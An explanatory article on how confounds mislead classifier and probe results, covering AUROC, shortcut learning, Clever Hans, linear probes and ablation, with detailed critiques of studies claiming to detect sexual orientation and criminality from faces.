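# What a Classifier Really Learned: Confounds and the Evidence Needed to Say a Model Represents a Concept

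## Background: prediction, confounds and what a probe can show

A classifier is a model that assigns inputs to categories. For example, a spam filter sorts email, and a medical program may sort X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Developers train a classifier on examples paired with the right answer, called the label. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The model can come to use any feature of the input that improves the match, including features the developers never considered. A confound is a feature that is correlated with the label in the data and could explain the classifier's success even if the classifier doesn't detect the trait it is claimed to detect.

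Confounds become a scientific problem when researchers infer from a classifier's success that, for example, faces carry signs of a person's politics or a language model represents truth internally. A prediction score alone doesn't show what the classifier picked up, so such conclusions need further tests.

### Held-out data and AUROC

Developers usually test a classifier on a held-out test set, which contains examples kept out of training and used only to score the finished model. A model that has only memorised its training examples will score poorly on this set, because memorised answers don't help with new examples.

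The simplest score is accuracy, the share of examples the model gets right. Most classifiers output a number rather than a verdict, though, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the number counts as a yes. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids that choice. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half:

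AUROC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ · P(s₊ = s₋)

Here s₊ is the score of the positive case and s₋ is the score of the negative case. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0 is a fully reversed ranking.

Neither score helps if the test data share the confound, and they usually do. Developers normally create a test set by splitting one collection at random, so whatever goes with the label in the training data also goes with it in the test data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a toy dataset of stars and moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small neural network easily classified new images of the same kind. When the images broke the link between location and shape, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned the objects' locations.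 At least three rules fitted the original data: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels (the moons were smaller). Testing on more data from the same source cannot show which rule the network learned. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a bigger collection seldom helps either, because systematic biases persist in large datasets.

The term "spurious correlation" can hide the difficulty. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) collects definitions of the term from the research literature, and one covers only correlations that hold in training data but not in test data. By that definition, the location of the stars would not count as spurious on an ordinary test set, because the correlation would hold there too.

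### A worked example

Suppose a dataset contains photographs of people from two equally large classes, A and B. In class A, 80% of the people wear glasses, compared with 20% in class B. A classifier predicts A for everyone who wears glasses and B for everyone else.

On ordinary held-out photographs, the classifier labels 80% of each class correctly, so its accuracy is 80%. Its AUROC is the probability that a random person from class A scores higher than a random person from class B, with ties counted as half. The person from A has glasses and the person from B does not in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs. In another 32%, both have glasses or neither does, so their scores tie. The AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.80.

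Among glasses-wearers alone, the rule gives everyone the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its accuracy misleadingly stays at 80%, because 80% of the glasses-wearers belong to class A and the rule calls all of them A. Always answering "A" without looking at the photographs would do equally well. On a decorrelated dataset, where half of each class wears glasses, accuracy and AUROC both drop to chance.

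Real classifiers often mix cues. Suppose another classifier uses both glasses and a second cue, but gives glasses more weight. The second cue is present in 70% of class A and 30% of class B, and is unrelated to glasses within each class.

| Test photographs | Glasses rule, accuracy | Glasses rule, AUROC | Glasses plus second sign, AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary held-out set | 80% | 0.80 | 0.86 |
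| Glasses-wearers only | 80% | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Half of each class wears glasses | 50% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Reversed: glasses on 20% of A, 80% of B | 20% | 0.20 | 0.26 |

The mixed classifier's AUROC falls when glasses no longer predict the class, but it stays above chance until glasses predict the wrong class. So a drop in AUROC on a decorrelated dataset shows that the confound contributed, and an AUROC still above 0.5 shows that something else did too. It does not show whether this second sign is a real mark of class A or another confound, such as hats.

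### Tests on the input

Removing the glasses from a photograph of someone in class A changes the rule's prediction to B, although the person is the same. The edited photograph is a counterfactual input, which is an input altered in only one respect to test whether the prediction changes. Input ablation is a less precise test that removes or masks part of the input, such as the strip around the eyes, to see whether the classifier still performs well. If it does, the masked part was not necessary, though the classifier may still have used it when it was there.

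Researchers build a decorrelated dataset so that the label and a suspected confound vary independently or in opposition. They don't have to edit individual inputs, but they must think of the confound beforehand. A negative control is a test on something that should yield no signal, such as random labels or an untrained network. If a signal appears anyway, it comes from the method or the data.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports a confound much like the glasses. In PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used collection of 9,963 images, about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag near the edge, which had gone unnoticed. Two classifiers scored very well on the collection's test images, although they used quite different rules. When the researchers cut out the tag, the output of one, a deep neural network,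 barely changed. The other, an older type called a Fisher vector classifier, became much less likely to answer "horse", and when they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, its answer changed from "car" to "horse". The deep network also relied partly on a confound when identifying aeroplanes, the plain blue padding added at the image borders to make the pictures square.

Decorrelated data can also be used to retrain a model, which tests whether there is anything left to learn once the confound is gone. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a network to distinguish binge drinkers from other middle-aged and older people by their brain scans. It reached 60.0% accuracy, where chance is 50%. After retraining on a sample in which sex was no longer correlated with drinking, it reached 53.3%, so most of the apparent trace of alcohol in the brain had been a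 difference between men and women.

### Clever Hans

The Clever Hans in Lapuschkin's title was a horse. In the early 1900s the schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited him in Germany as an animal that could read, spell and calculate, tapping out answers with a hoof. A commission investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans*, first published in German in 1907, describes the experiments that settled the question.

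Pfungst varied whether the questioner knew the answer. Shown number cards, Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner had seen the card, and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody present had. In another series, two people each whispered a number into the horse's ear for Hans to add, so neither knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when both people knew the sum. The questioner had known the answer in every earlier exhibition, so those exhibitions could not show whether Hans could answer without such a questioner.

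Pfungst next ran an input ablation by putting large blinders on Hans. Hans was right in 89% of 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of 35 in which he could not. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort cannot explain the failures. In an earlier attempt with smaller blinders, he was right in 24% of trials when the questioner seemed to be out of view and in 72% of the many trials where Pfungst could not be sure. An incomplete ablation like this can hide reliance on a confound, as it did for observers who counted the doubtful trials as blind ones and concluded that Hans needed no visual cue.

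The cue was posture. Questioners bent forward slightly after posing a problem, which started Hans tapping, and involuntarily gave a tiny upward jerk of the head when he reached the right number, which stopped him. Pfungst then produced wrong answers on purpose. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but held still until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six tests of this sort gave similar results. They are the strongest part of the case because they show that a questioner could determine Hans's answer by controlling the cue, as well as that Hans failed without it.

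### Activations and linear probes

Researchers can also examine a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. A network works in successive layers, and the activations at one layer form a list, or vector, written h. A linear probe is a classifier trained on these vectors to predict a label from a weighted sum of each vector's entries. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in a network without influencing it.

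To build one, researchers run labelled inputs through the finished network, record h at a chosen layer, and fit a probe while leaving the network itself alone. The most common choice is logistic regression:

p(trait | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The vector w holds one weight for each activation, w · h is the weighted sum, and b is a constant. The function σ converts the result into a probability p between 0 and 1. We fit w and b by minimising the average of −log p over examples with the trait plus the average of −log(1 − p) over examples without it, which penalises confident mistakes most. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations. Moving h along w raises the predicted probability, and moving it at right angles to w leaves the probability unchanged.

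If the probe does well on held-out examples, the trait is decodable, meaning that a probe can read it from the activations, whether or not the model uses it. But a probe is itself a classifier, with its own training set and labels, so the same worries about confounds apply to it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains that a probe's score depends on the probe and the data used to fit it, as well as on the network under study and that network's training data. For example, a probe for class A, fitted to a face-recognition network's activations on the photographs above, could reach an AUROC of 0.80 by detecting the glasses.

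Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how accurately a probe can detect an object when it learns only from things that tend to appear with it. They trained a probe for each of 148 everyday objects, such as horses and cars, on the activations of an image network. They then trained a second probe for each object, using the first probe's false positives as the "positive" examples, so the second "horse" probe had no horses among its examples. When tested on detecting the actual objects, the first probes averaged 81% accuracy and the second 74%, where chance is 50%. The two sets of probes also pointed in similar directions. A probe with 81% accuracy could therefore be relying largely on context, such as stables and riders in the case of horses.

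The dataset used for probing can create a signal too. Rane and colleagues took a skin-cancer network that had never seen an artificial mark, a microscope lens, during training. They probed its last layers for the mark, using test images in which the mark was increasingly correlated with melanoma. The probe's score rose with the correlation, though the network could not have learned to rely on the mark. This is probably because the probe can use the network's detection of melanoma to predict anything that accompanies melanoma in the test images.

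A probe can be accurate even on a network that has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio placed probes in an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and the network's random transformations cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. Without this negative control, a reader might credit the 98% accuracy to training. For this reason, researchers also train probes on random labels to see how much they can memorise.

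### Four claims of rising strength

Reports of a successful classifier or probe tend to slide between four claims:

1. The trait is predictable from the input. Some classifier, given the photograph or the text, beats chance.
2. The trait is decodable from the activations. A probe can read it from what a particular network computes.
3. The model uses the information. Removing or altering it changes what the model does.
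4. The model represents the concept. What it encodes and uses is the trait itself, and not something that usually comes with it.

If a trait can be decoded from a layer's activations, it can also be predicted from the input, because the layer computes its activations from the input and cannot add information about the trait. Alain and Bengio make this point using the data processing inequality. A network can, however, make the information easier to read. In ResNet-50, a trained image classifier, a linear probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99% of test images, while a probe near the end of the network misclassified 31%. When a linear probe can decode a trait, the layer contains information about it in an easily readable form.

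Showing that a model uses the information a probe finds requires an intervention. Activation ablation removes a direction or subspace from the activations while the model runs, for instance by subtracting from h its component along w. If this changes the output more than removing random directions of the same size does, the model was using some information in the removed direction or subspace.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran this comparison on a probe that reads from a language model's activations whether a statement is true. They split the activations into thousands of features and ranked them by how strongly the probe weighted them, then by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. Two features were in the top sixteen of both rankings. Removing sixteen features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the model's answers,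 and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing sixteen that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. On statements not used for the ranking, the gap was smaller. Removing the features high on both lists flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for the probe-only features and 1% for random ones. The probe's weights were therefore of some use in identifying the features the model used, but were a poor guide overall.

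A probe can also fail on activations that affect a model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image networks that count objects, using patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. In the middle layers, patching the activations corresponding to the objects changed the answer, though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from these activations, but patching them no longer changed the answer. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use the activations being probed.

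Researchers can also add a direction instead of removing it, a method called steering. If steering along w reliably changes the behaviour in question, that is evidence of causal influence. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that steering may alter several features at once or work through a pathway the model does not normally use.

Prediction, decoding and ablation do not by themselves establish that a model represents a concept. For the classifier that sorts people by their glasses, class A can be predicted from the photographs and decoded from the activations, and the predictions collapse if researchers delete the direction their probe found. The model does use that direction, but it is a direction for glasses. Ablation alone cannot show this, because deleting "glasses" and deleting "class A" are the same operation as long as the two go together.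 Only inputs that separate them can show which one the direction follows. Philosophers add further conditions for calling such a state a representation.

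## Sexual orientation from dating-site photographs

People choose the photographs they post on a dating site, and they generally want strangers to know which sex they are interested in, so these photographs are risky evidence about faces. Wang and Kosinski (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate Than Humans*, used such photographs to train a classifier that could usually tell a gay person from a straight one. They attributed much of its success to face shape, which they linked to prenatal hormones. Critics replied that make-up, glasses and camera angle could produce similar scores.

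### The classifier and its scores

The study used 35,326 images from public profiles on an American dating site. About half showed people looking for a partner of their own sex, and everyone in the sample was white. The labels came from the profiles, so a man looking for men counted as gay and a man looking for women as straight.

Wang and Kosinski used VGG-Face, a neural network that other researchers had trained to recognise celebrities. They removed its last layer, which names the person. The remaining layers turn a cropped photograph into 4,096 numbers describing the face. Wang and Kosinski compressed these to 500 and fitted a logistic regression to predict the sexual-orientation label from them, with separate models for men and women. The result is a linear probe on a face-recognition network. Recognising celebrities doesn't require knowing their sexual orientation, so the dispute is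 about which features of the photographs the probe picked up, not whether VGG-Face uses that information.

Given one photograph of a gay man and one of a straight man, the classifier identified the gay man in 81% of pairs, and it scored 71% on the same task for women. With five photographs of each person, the scores rose to 91% for men and 83% for women. Human judges shown the same kind of pair scored 61% for men and 54% for women. These percentages are AUROCs, so guessing would give 50%.

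They don't give the share of people the classifier would label correctly in the general population, where gay people are a minority. Kosinski and Wang, in an *Author Note* that they have kept updating since publication, imagine 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, and a classifier with an AUROC of 0.91. Among the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 would be gay, compared with seven in a random hundred. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, emphasise the errors instead. Suppose 4% of people are gay and a classifier labels 90% of each group correctly. The chance that someone it labels gay really is gay is then

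0.04 × 0.9 / (0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 0.27

Both calculations are sound. A classifier like this could help a hostile government draw up a list of suspects, and most of the people on a long list would still be straight.

### From prediction to hormones

To find out what the classifier had learned, Wang and Kosinski separately averaged the faces it rated most likely to be gay and those it rated most likely to be straight. Among men, the average gay face had a narrower jaw, a longer nose and a larger forehead than the average straight face. Among women, the average lesbian face had a larger jaw and a smaller forehead. Wang and Kosinski described the gay faces as "gender atypical". They supported this using a second classifier trained to tell men from women, taking its estimate that a face was female as a measure of femininity. By this measure, gay men's faces were more feminine than straight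 men's, and lesbians' faces were more masculine than straight women's.

This fits the prenatal hormone theory of sexual orientation, which holds that male fetuses that get too little androgen, and female fetuses that get too much, are more likely to become gay adults. Androgens are hormones that drive the development of male characteristics. Because they also affect the face, the theory predicts that gay people's faces will be somewhat atypical for their sex.

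The argument moves from prediction to anatomy to hormones. The 81% is evidence that photographs from this site predict orientation. To show that the prediction rests on anatomy, researchers would have to rule out differences in how people groom and photograph themselves. Even a proven difference in anatomy would not establish its cause, since the study did not measure hormones.

The femininity measure is also confounded. Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, point out that the case for gender-atypical faces depended on this second classifier. A network that sorts men from women in ordinary photographs can use make-up and plucked eyebrows as well as jaw shape. A lesbian who wears no eye make-up might therefore get a "masculine" score even if her face is typically female.

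Gelman and colleagues accept the classification results but reject the causal story. They quote Wang and Kosinski's stated aim to "advance our understanding of the origins of sexual orientation" and reply that the data contain no evidence on the subject. In their note, Kosinski and Wang now write that they never designed the study to explore those origins, and that their results' agreement with the hormone theory doesn't prove the theory. But they still call that agreement perhaps the most important reason to think the classifier detected real facial differences.

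That reason is weak because the rival explanation predicts much the same thing. Kosinski and Wang report that the lesbians in their sample wore less eye make-up and less revealing clothes, smiled less, and tended to wear baseball caps. If gay people groom and pose in less gender-typical ways, their photographs will look gender-atypical whatever the shape of their faces.

### What a survey could predict without photographs

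In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell tested the rival explanation with a questionnaire. They had noticed that in Wang and Kosinski's composite pictures the average straight woman seemed to wear eyeshadow, the average lesbian did not, and the average gay man wore glasses. They asked 8,000 Americans their gender and orientation, along with 77 yes/no questions such as "Do you wear eyeshadow?" and "Do you have a beard?", and the answers matched the composites.

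They then worked out how well the answers alone could distinguish a lesbian from a straight woman. Their simplest rule was to guess that the woman who wears eyeshadow is straight, and to toss a coin if both or neither do. It was right for 63% of pairs. For any yes/no cue like this,

AUROC = ½ + ½ (p₁ − p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two groups that have the cue. A score of 63% therefore needs a gap of only 26 percentage points in eyeshadow use. Height did much worse. About 10% of the lesbians were taller than 5 feet 9 inches, compared with 5% of the straight women, but guessing from height alone was right only 51% of the time. A ratio of two to one can sound impressive and still be nearly useless for prediction when few people in either group have the feature.

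Adding six more questions to the one about eyeshadow raised the score to 70%, one percentage point below Wang and Kosinski's classifier. The added questions were about make-up in general, coloured lipstick, long hair, short hair, working outdoors and liking how one looks in glasses.

The survey results also suggested simpler explanations for differences that Wang and Kosinski had tentatively linked to hormones. The two researchers had proposed that gay men might have sparser beards because of low androgen exposure before birth. Among survey respondents under 31, men attracted only to women were 75% more likely to have a beard, moustache or goatee. But same-sex-attracted men in their forties had as much facial hair as other men of that age, which suggests that the difference among younger men was due to fashion. Wang and Kosinski also found that straight men's faces were darker in their composites,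 and noted that testosterone can darken the skin. But straight men in the survey were more likely to work outdoors, which could also explain the difference.

None of this explains the differences in the outline of the face. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues proposed that these come from camera angle. A photograph taken from slightly below enlarges the chin, shortens the nose and shrinks the forehead, which are the features Wang and Kosinski found in the average straight man. If straight men tend to hold the camera low, straight women high, and gay people of both sexes level, identical faces would produce the reported pattern. The composites offer some support, since the nostrils, which show more from below, are darker in the average straight man than in the average gay man, and the reverse is true for women.

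VGG-Face's output also contains information about pose and expression. Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, trained classifiers on that output. One distinguished happy faces from neutral ones with 92% accuracy, and another identified the right-facing faces in a set of 576 images without error.

So cues of presentation are enough to produce a score like the one Wang and Kosinski got for women, but this doesn't show that their classifier relied on those cues. The survey respondents were not the people in the photographs, and someone who sometimes wears eyeshadow may not have worn it for her profile picture. Two classifiers can also reach 70% using different features, just as either shape or location was enough to sort the stars and moons in the toy dataset of Geirhos and colleagues. White's results are similarly limited, because they show that pose and smiling can be decoded from VGG-Face's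 output but not that the regression gave them any weight. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also give no survey-based score for men, for whom Wang and Kosinski's classifier did best.

### The authors' defence

Kosinski and Wang agree that gay and straight people groom themselves differently, but they deny that this is the whole explanation. They add that even if it were, a program that detects orientation would still threaten people's privacy, because people choose many of their grooming habits unconsciously. This seems right, so the privacy warning doesn't depend on whether the program also detects differences in anatomy.

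On anatomy, they argue that VGG-Face learned to recognise the same person in different pictures, so it should concentrate on features that stay fixed when someone changes their make-up or turns their head. That is reasonable, but White's results show that VGG-Face doesn't discard pose or expression. They also cropped the photographs to the face and produced heatmaps showing that the classifier responded to the face rather than the background. These checks don't separate anatomy from presentation, because glasses, eyeshadow and beards are also on the face.

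They also tested the classifier on Facebook photographs and report similar accuracy, although Gelman and colleagues say it worked less well there. The test used around 900 photographs of white men who were looking for a male partner and had liked at least two pages such as "I love being gay". Like the dating-site users, these men were open about their orientation and had chosen how to present themselves. Testing on a second website rules out a quirk of the dating site, such as the way it processed images, but the suspected confound was probably present on both sites.

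In their defence, Kosinski and Wang also note that people judged the dating photographs no more accurately than people in earlier studies had judged standardised laboratory pictures. They conclude that the dating photographs were not especially revealing, at least to humans. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues read the earlier research differently, citing several studies in which judges did no better than chance on well-controlled photographs, and one in which accuracy fell from 58% to 52% when friends, rather than the men themselves, had posted the pictures.

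Psychologists also disagree about whether picture quality distorted those earlier studies. In 2016 William Cox and colleagues reported that the gay people's photographs in their own materials were of higher quality than the straight people's, and suggested that this explained judges' success in general. *Evidence for the absence of stimulus quality differences*, a reply by researchers in the field, disputes that conclusion based on checks of the photographs from 61 of their studies. In any case, human judges are a poor guide to what a classifier can find. Kosinski and Wang themselves argue that algorithms can detect facial cues people miss, and the same applies to cues of lighting or grooming.

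Wang and Kosinski's best evidence is a test on face shape. They used a program called Face++ to mark points along the eyes, nose, mouth, eyebrows and outline of each face, and trained a classifier on the distances between the points. The classifier received no colour or texture, so it had no direct information about make-up or glasses. With five pictures per person, it scored 85% for men and 70% for women. Using only the outline of the face, it scored 75% and 63%. Eyeshadow can't explain that result, but camera angle and facial expression still could, because both move the points.

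### Leuner's replication

Leuner's master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, *A Replication Study* (2018), repeated the main experiments on 20,910 new photographs from dating sites. The people pictured came from many countries, and most were white or Asian. Leuner rebuilt the VGG-Face and Face++ classifiers and added one that received only photographs blurred into a five-by-five grid of coloured squares.

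| Basis for the guess, with one photograph per person where used | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-Face features, original study | 81% | 71% |
| Human judges, original study | 61% | 54% |
| Seven survey answers, no photograph | not reported | 70% |
| VGG-Face features, replication | 68% | 77% |
| Face shape, replication | 62% | 72% |
| 25 blurred colours, replication | 63% | 72% |

The blurred squares don't preserve the shape of the nose or jaw, yet they predicted orientation as well as the face-shape measurements did. Straight women and gay men appeared in brighter pictures, and Leuner lists several possible causes, including skin, make-up, lighting, phone cameras and editing. Like the survey, this result shows that some information is sufficient for prediction. Crude colour information was available to the VGG-Face classifier, but the result doesn't show how much the classifier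 used it.

The replication also differs from the original in ways that the hormone theory does not easily explain. The original classifiers were more accurate for men, while Leuner's were more accurate for women. The outline of the face was at least as predictive as any other part in the original study but among the least predictive in Leuner's, where the eyes did best for women and the eyes and eyebrows did best for men. A stable anatomical signal should be more consistent across datasets. However, the samples differed in ethnicity and nationality, and Leuner suggests that some transgender women among the straight women may have made the female groups easier to tell apart.

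Leuner's data contain a more basic confound. All the photographs of straight people came from one general dating site. That site had too few gay users, so Leuner added photographs from a site for gay men and another for gay women. About 90% of the gay men's photographs he downloaded, and 93% of the gay women's, came from these two sites. If the final sample kept those proportions, a classifier that recognised only the website could score about 95%. Leuner mentions that sites may compress images differently and leave traces a classifier could detect. Testing on held-out photographs from the same three sites would not reveal the problem.

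He also describes splitting the photographs at random for training and testing, and mentions no step to keep all of one person's pictures in the same set. VGG-Face is built to recognise individuals, so the classifier may sometimes have recognised a person from the training set. Most people in the sample had only one picture, which limits the effect on the scores in the table. The effect could be larger for his scores with three pictures per person, 78% for men and 88% for women, because everyone in that test had several pictures.

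Leuner ran three further tests of the critics' explanations. One used pairs of portraits that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had taken of themselves, with one portrait styled and posed to look stereotypically straight and the other stereotypically gay. All three classifiers gave the same label to both portraits in each pair. The pairs are a kind of counterfactual input, and the result counts against the idea that glasses, stubble and camera angle can easily flip a prediction, but the test included only three people. Even the blurred-colour classifier gave both portraits the same label, perhaps because, as Leuner notes, the portraits in a pair had similar lighting, backgrounds and clothes.

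Leuner then built datasets of men in which facial hair or glasses were no longer correlated with sexual orientation. When half the men in each group had facial hair, the VGG-Face classifier scored 67%, one point lower than before. Balancing glasses in the same way gave the same score. These results are weaker evidence than they seem. In the full sample, 57% of straight men and 44% of gay men had facial hair, so facial hair alone could yield a score of only about 57%. Gay and straight men wore glasses equally often, so there was no correlation to remove. Glasses were a real confound among women, since 20% of the gay women and 4% of the straight women wore them, but Leuner had too few straight women with glasses to run the test. He didn't control for make-up.

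To test camera angle, Leuner correlated the vertical angle of the head with sexual orientation and found 0.10 for women and 0.03 for men. If the angles follow bell curves of equal width, those correlations would allow scores of about 56% and 52%, well below the 72% and 62% achieved using face shape. So vertical angle alone probably doesn't explain the face-shape result in these data, especially as Leuner had already discarded photographs with large angles. Sideways tilt had a stronger correlation among men, 0.16, but tilting a picture doesn't change the distances between points on a face. Expression remains a possible explanation, because the gay men in his composites smiled noticeably more than the straight men.

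### Later evidence

Dawei Wang's replication, *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), appeared in the same journal as the original study. It found that gay people on a dating site were more likely to wear glasses in their pictures and that gay men uploaded brighter images than straight men. Wang then masked the photographs step by step until only a thin border of background was left. Those pixels still predicted orientation better than chance, and so did three numbers giving the overall brightness of red, green and blue in a blurred picture.

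The border is a useful negative control because a strip of wall or sky should contain no information about facial anatomy. The signal there must come from how or where people took, chose or edited their pictures. Dawei Wang concludes that the algorithm used such differences in presentation. Masking and blurring alone support only the weaker claim that these cues are enough to predict orientation to some extent. A classifier given the whole face might rely on them heavily or hardly at all.

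Kosinski and Wang cite both Leuner and Dawei Wang as successful replications. Both studies did predict sexual orientation from photographs, but neither confirmed that the predictions rely on anatomy.

The original data also remain in dispute. *Gayface Data Replicability Problems* (Gelman, 2024) presents an anonymous reanalysis of the files that Wang and Kosinski shared. The original paper reports 3,947 gay men and 3,441 lesbians after the researchers trimmed the sample to balance the groups. The critics shuffled the shared data five million times, repeating the trimming each time, and never got fewer than 3,994 gay men or 3,760 lesbians. They also shuffled a later version of the files once, reran the classifier and got AUROCs below 0.57. They suspect that someone arranged the data by hand.

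Gelman doubts that this is the only possible explanation, and he did not check the data or run the code himself. Wang and Kosinski had added a little random noise to the shared files to protect people's identities, but that should not lower the score from 0.81 to 0.57. A mistake in the reanalysis could. For instance, if the shuffling separated the faces from their labels, the score would fall to about chance. Until someone traces the discrepancy, the exact figures of 81% and 71% deserve some caution. Dawei Wang's study supports the broader finding that self-posted photographs predict orientation, as does Leuner's, though less securely because of the three websites.

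An experiment with image generators shows that a classifier can distinguish faces labelled "gay" from faces labelled "straight" using stereotypes alone. Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Physiognomy Revisited*, started from 1,002 computer-generated faces of people who do not exist. They asked models from Google and OpenAI to make each person look gay or straight, combined with one of four ethnic labels, and forbade flags, symbols and extra people. The models usually complied, although they nearly always refused to guess anyone's orientation from a picture. Classifiers trained on the results distinguished the "gay" versions from the "straight" ones with 83% to 88% accuracy. As a negative control, Datta and colleagues trained classifiers to separate two random halves of the "gay" images, and did the same with the "straight" ones. Those classifiers were 50% to 53% accurate.

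These invented people have no sexual orientation, and the "gay" and "straight" versions came from the same starting faces, so the classifiers could only have learned what the image generators had changed. Datta and colleagues estimated that skin and hair mattered most to a classifier, with hair counting for much more in women's faces than in men's. These results show that a classifier can sort "gay" from "straight" faces with high accuracy when there is no anatomical difference to find. They are not direct evidence about real dating profiles, where people's choices may or may not follow the same stereotypes.

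### What remains undetermined

Nobody in this dispute has established how much of the original 81% came from anatomy. The face-shape results are the best evidence that anatomy played some part, but smiling and camera distance can also change the apparent shape of a face. The colour and background results make it very plausible that presentation contributed, but they don't measure how much. To measure this, researchers could edit make-up, glasses, brightness and expression one at a time in thousands of photographs and record how the original classifier's scores change. They could also photograph gay and straight volunteers under the same conditions, without make-up and with neutral expressions, as has been done in studies of political views. If a classifier still succeeded on those pictures, the case for anatomy would be much stronger, though researchers would need separate evidence to explain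 what caused the difference.

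## Criminality and political views from faces: what standardised photographs change

Photographing everyone the same way directly tests whether judgements from faces depend on how people present themselves. Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?* describes a study in which people guessed strangers' social class. They were right about 57% of the time with pictures from dating sites, but only 51.5% of the time with pictures taken under standardised conditions.

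Two claims about classifiers differ in where the photographs came from. A study of criminality took its "criminal" photographs from the police and the others from the web. Michal Kosinski, who co-wrote the study of sexual orientation, studied political views first with profile pictures and later with laboratory portraits.

### Police files and company websites

In *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images*, Wu and Zhang (2016) used 1,856 identity-style photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, none with facial hair or scars. They labelled 730 of the men as criminals, taking 330 of their photographs from published notices of wanted suspects and 400 from a city police department. A web crawler collected the other 1,126. Organisations such as law firms and estate agents had taken most of these for their own websites.

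The best of four classifiers, a neural network, was 89.5% accurate, with an AUROC of 0.95. Always answering "not a criminal" would have been 61% accurate. Wu and Zhang wrote that their results "empirically establish the validity of automated face-induced inference on criminality".

They had anticipated some objections, so they cut away the background, converted the pictures to greyscale and evened out the brightness. As a negative control, they also assigned the labels at random, and accuracy fell to 48%. This is good evidence against mere memorisation. But random labels also have no connection with where a picture came from, so a classifier that had learned only to distinguish police photographs from company photographs would show the same drop in accuracy.

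Wu and Zhang then added visible noise to the pictures to mask any trace of particular cameras, and the network was still 77% accurate. Simpler classifiers that received only the positions of points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth scored 79% to 84% on the clean pictures. Camera traces therefore can't be the whole explanation, but expression could still be part of it, because it affects the position of the mouth corners.

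Three measurements differed most between the groups. The men labelled as criminals had a more curved upper lip, a smaller angle between lines drawn from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth, and slightly less distance between the eyes. *Criminal machine learning*, a case study from the Calling Bullshit course, explains the first two differences by smiling. A smile straightens the upper lip and spreads the corners of the mouth, and people choose pleasant pictures for a company website. In the averaged faces that Wu and Zhang published, the critics saw frowns on the criminals and faint smiles on the others. Smiling doesn't explain the distance between the eyes as readily, but that was the smallest of the three differences.

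In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, Wu and Zhang said they had controlled for smiling, and that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the averaged faces. Those viewers did find the non-criminals somewhat more relaxed, and Wu and Zhang admitted that they had not controlled for such faint differences. In doing so they conceded most of the objection, because a relaxed expression, like a smile, is not part of facial structure.

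Critics had also noticed that the non-criminals shown in the paper wore white collars and the criminals did not. Wu and Zhang replied that they had cropped out the clothes before training, but they apologised for being unable to control for social class and guessed that accuracy would drop if they could. Andrews, Smart and Birhane add in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* that the criminals shown looked older. Restricting the sample to men between 18 and 55 still allows a large age difference between the two groups.

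The labels are also a problem, because a conviction records a court's decision, and Calling Bullshit cites research showing that juries convict unattractive defendants more often. The classifier might therefore have learned which faces look guilty to a court. Wu and Zhang agreed that taking convictions at face value was "a serious oversight". They also said they had aimed to teach machines the first impressions people form of strangers. That goal is more modest, but it doesn't match their training data, whose labels came from the justice system rather than from people's impressions.

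### When every label has its own source

In *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (2020), Bowyer, King and colleagues object that the source of a photograph perfectly predicted its label. This is a more complete version of the website confound in Leuner's data. They make the same objection to a 2020 paper by Hashemi and Hall, who reported 97% accuracy. The "criminals" in that paper were printed mugshots, all digitised with the same model of camera, while the "non-criminals" came from five other collections. A mugshot also shows only that the police arrested someone. The journal later retracted the paper, and McGill University attributes the retraction to the lack of ethics approval.

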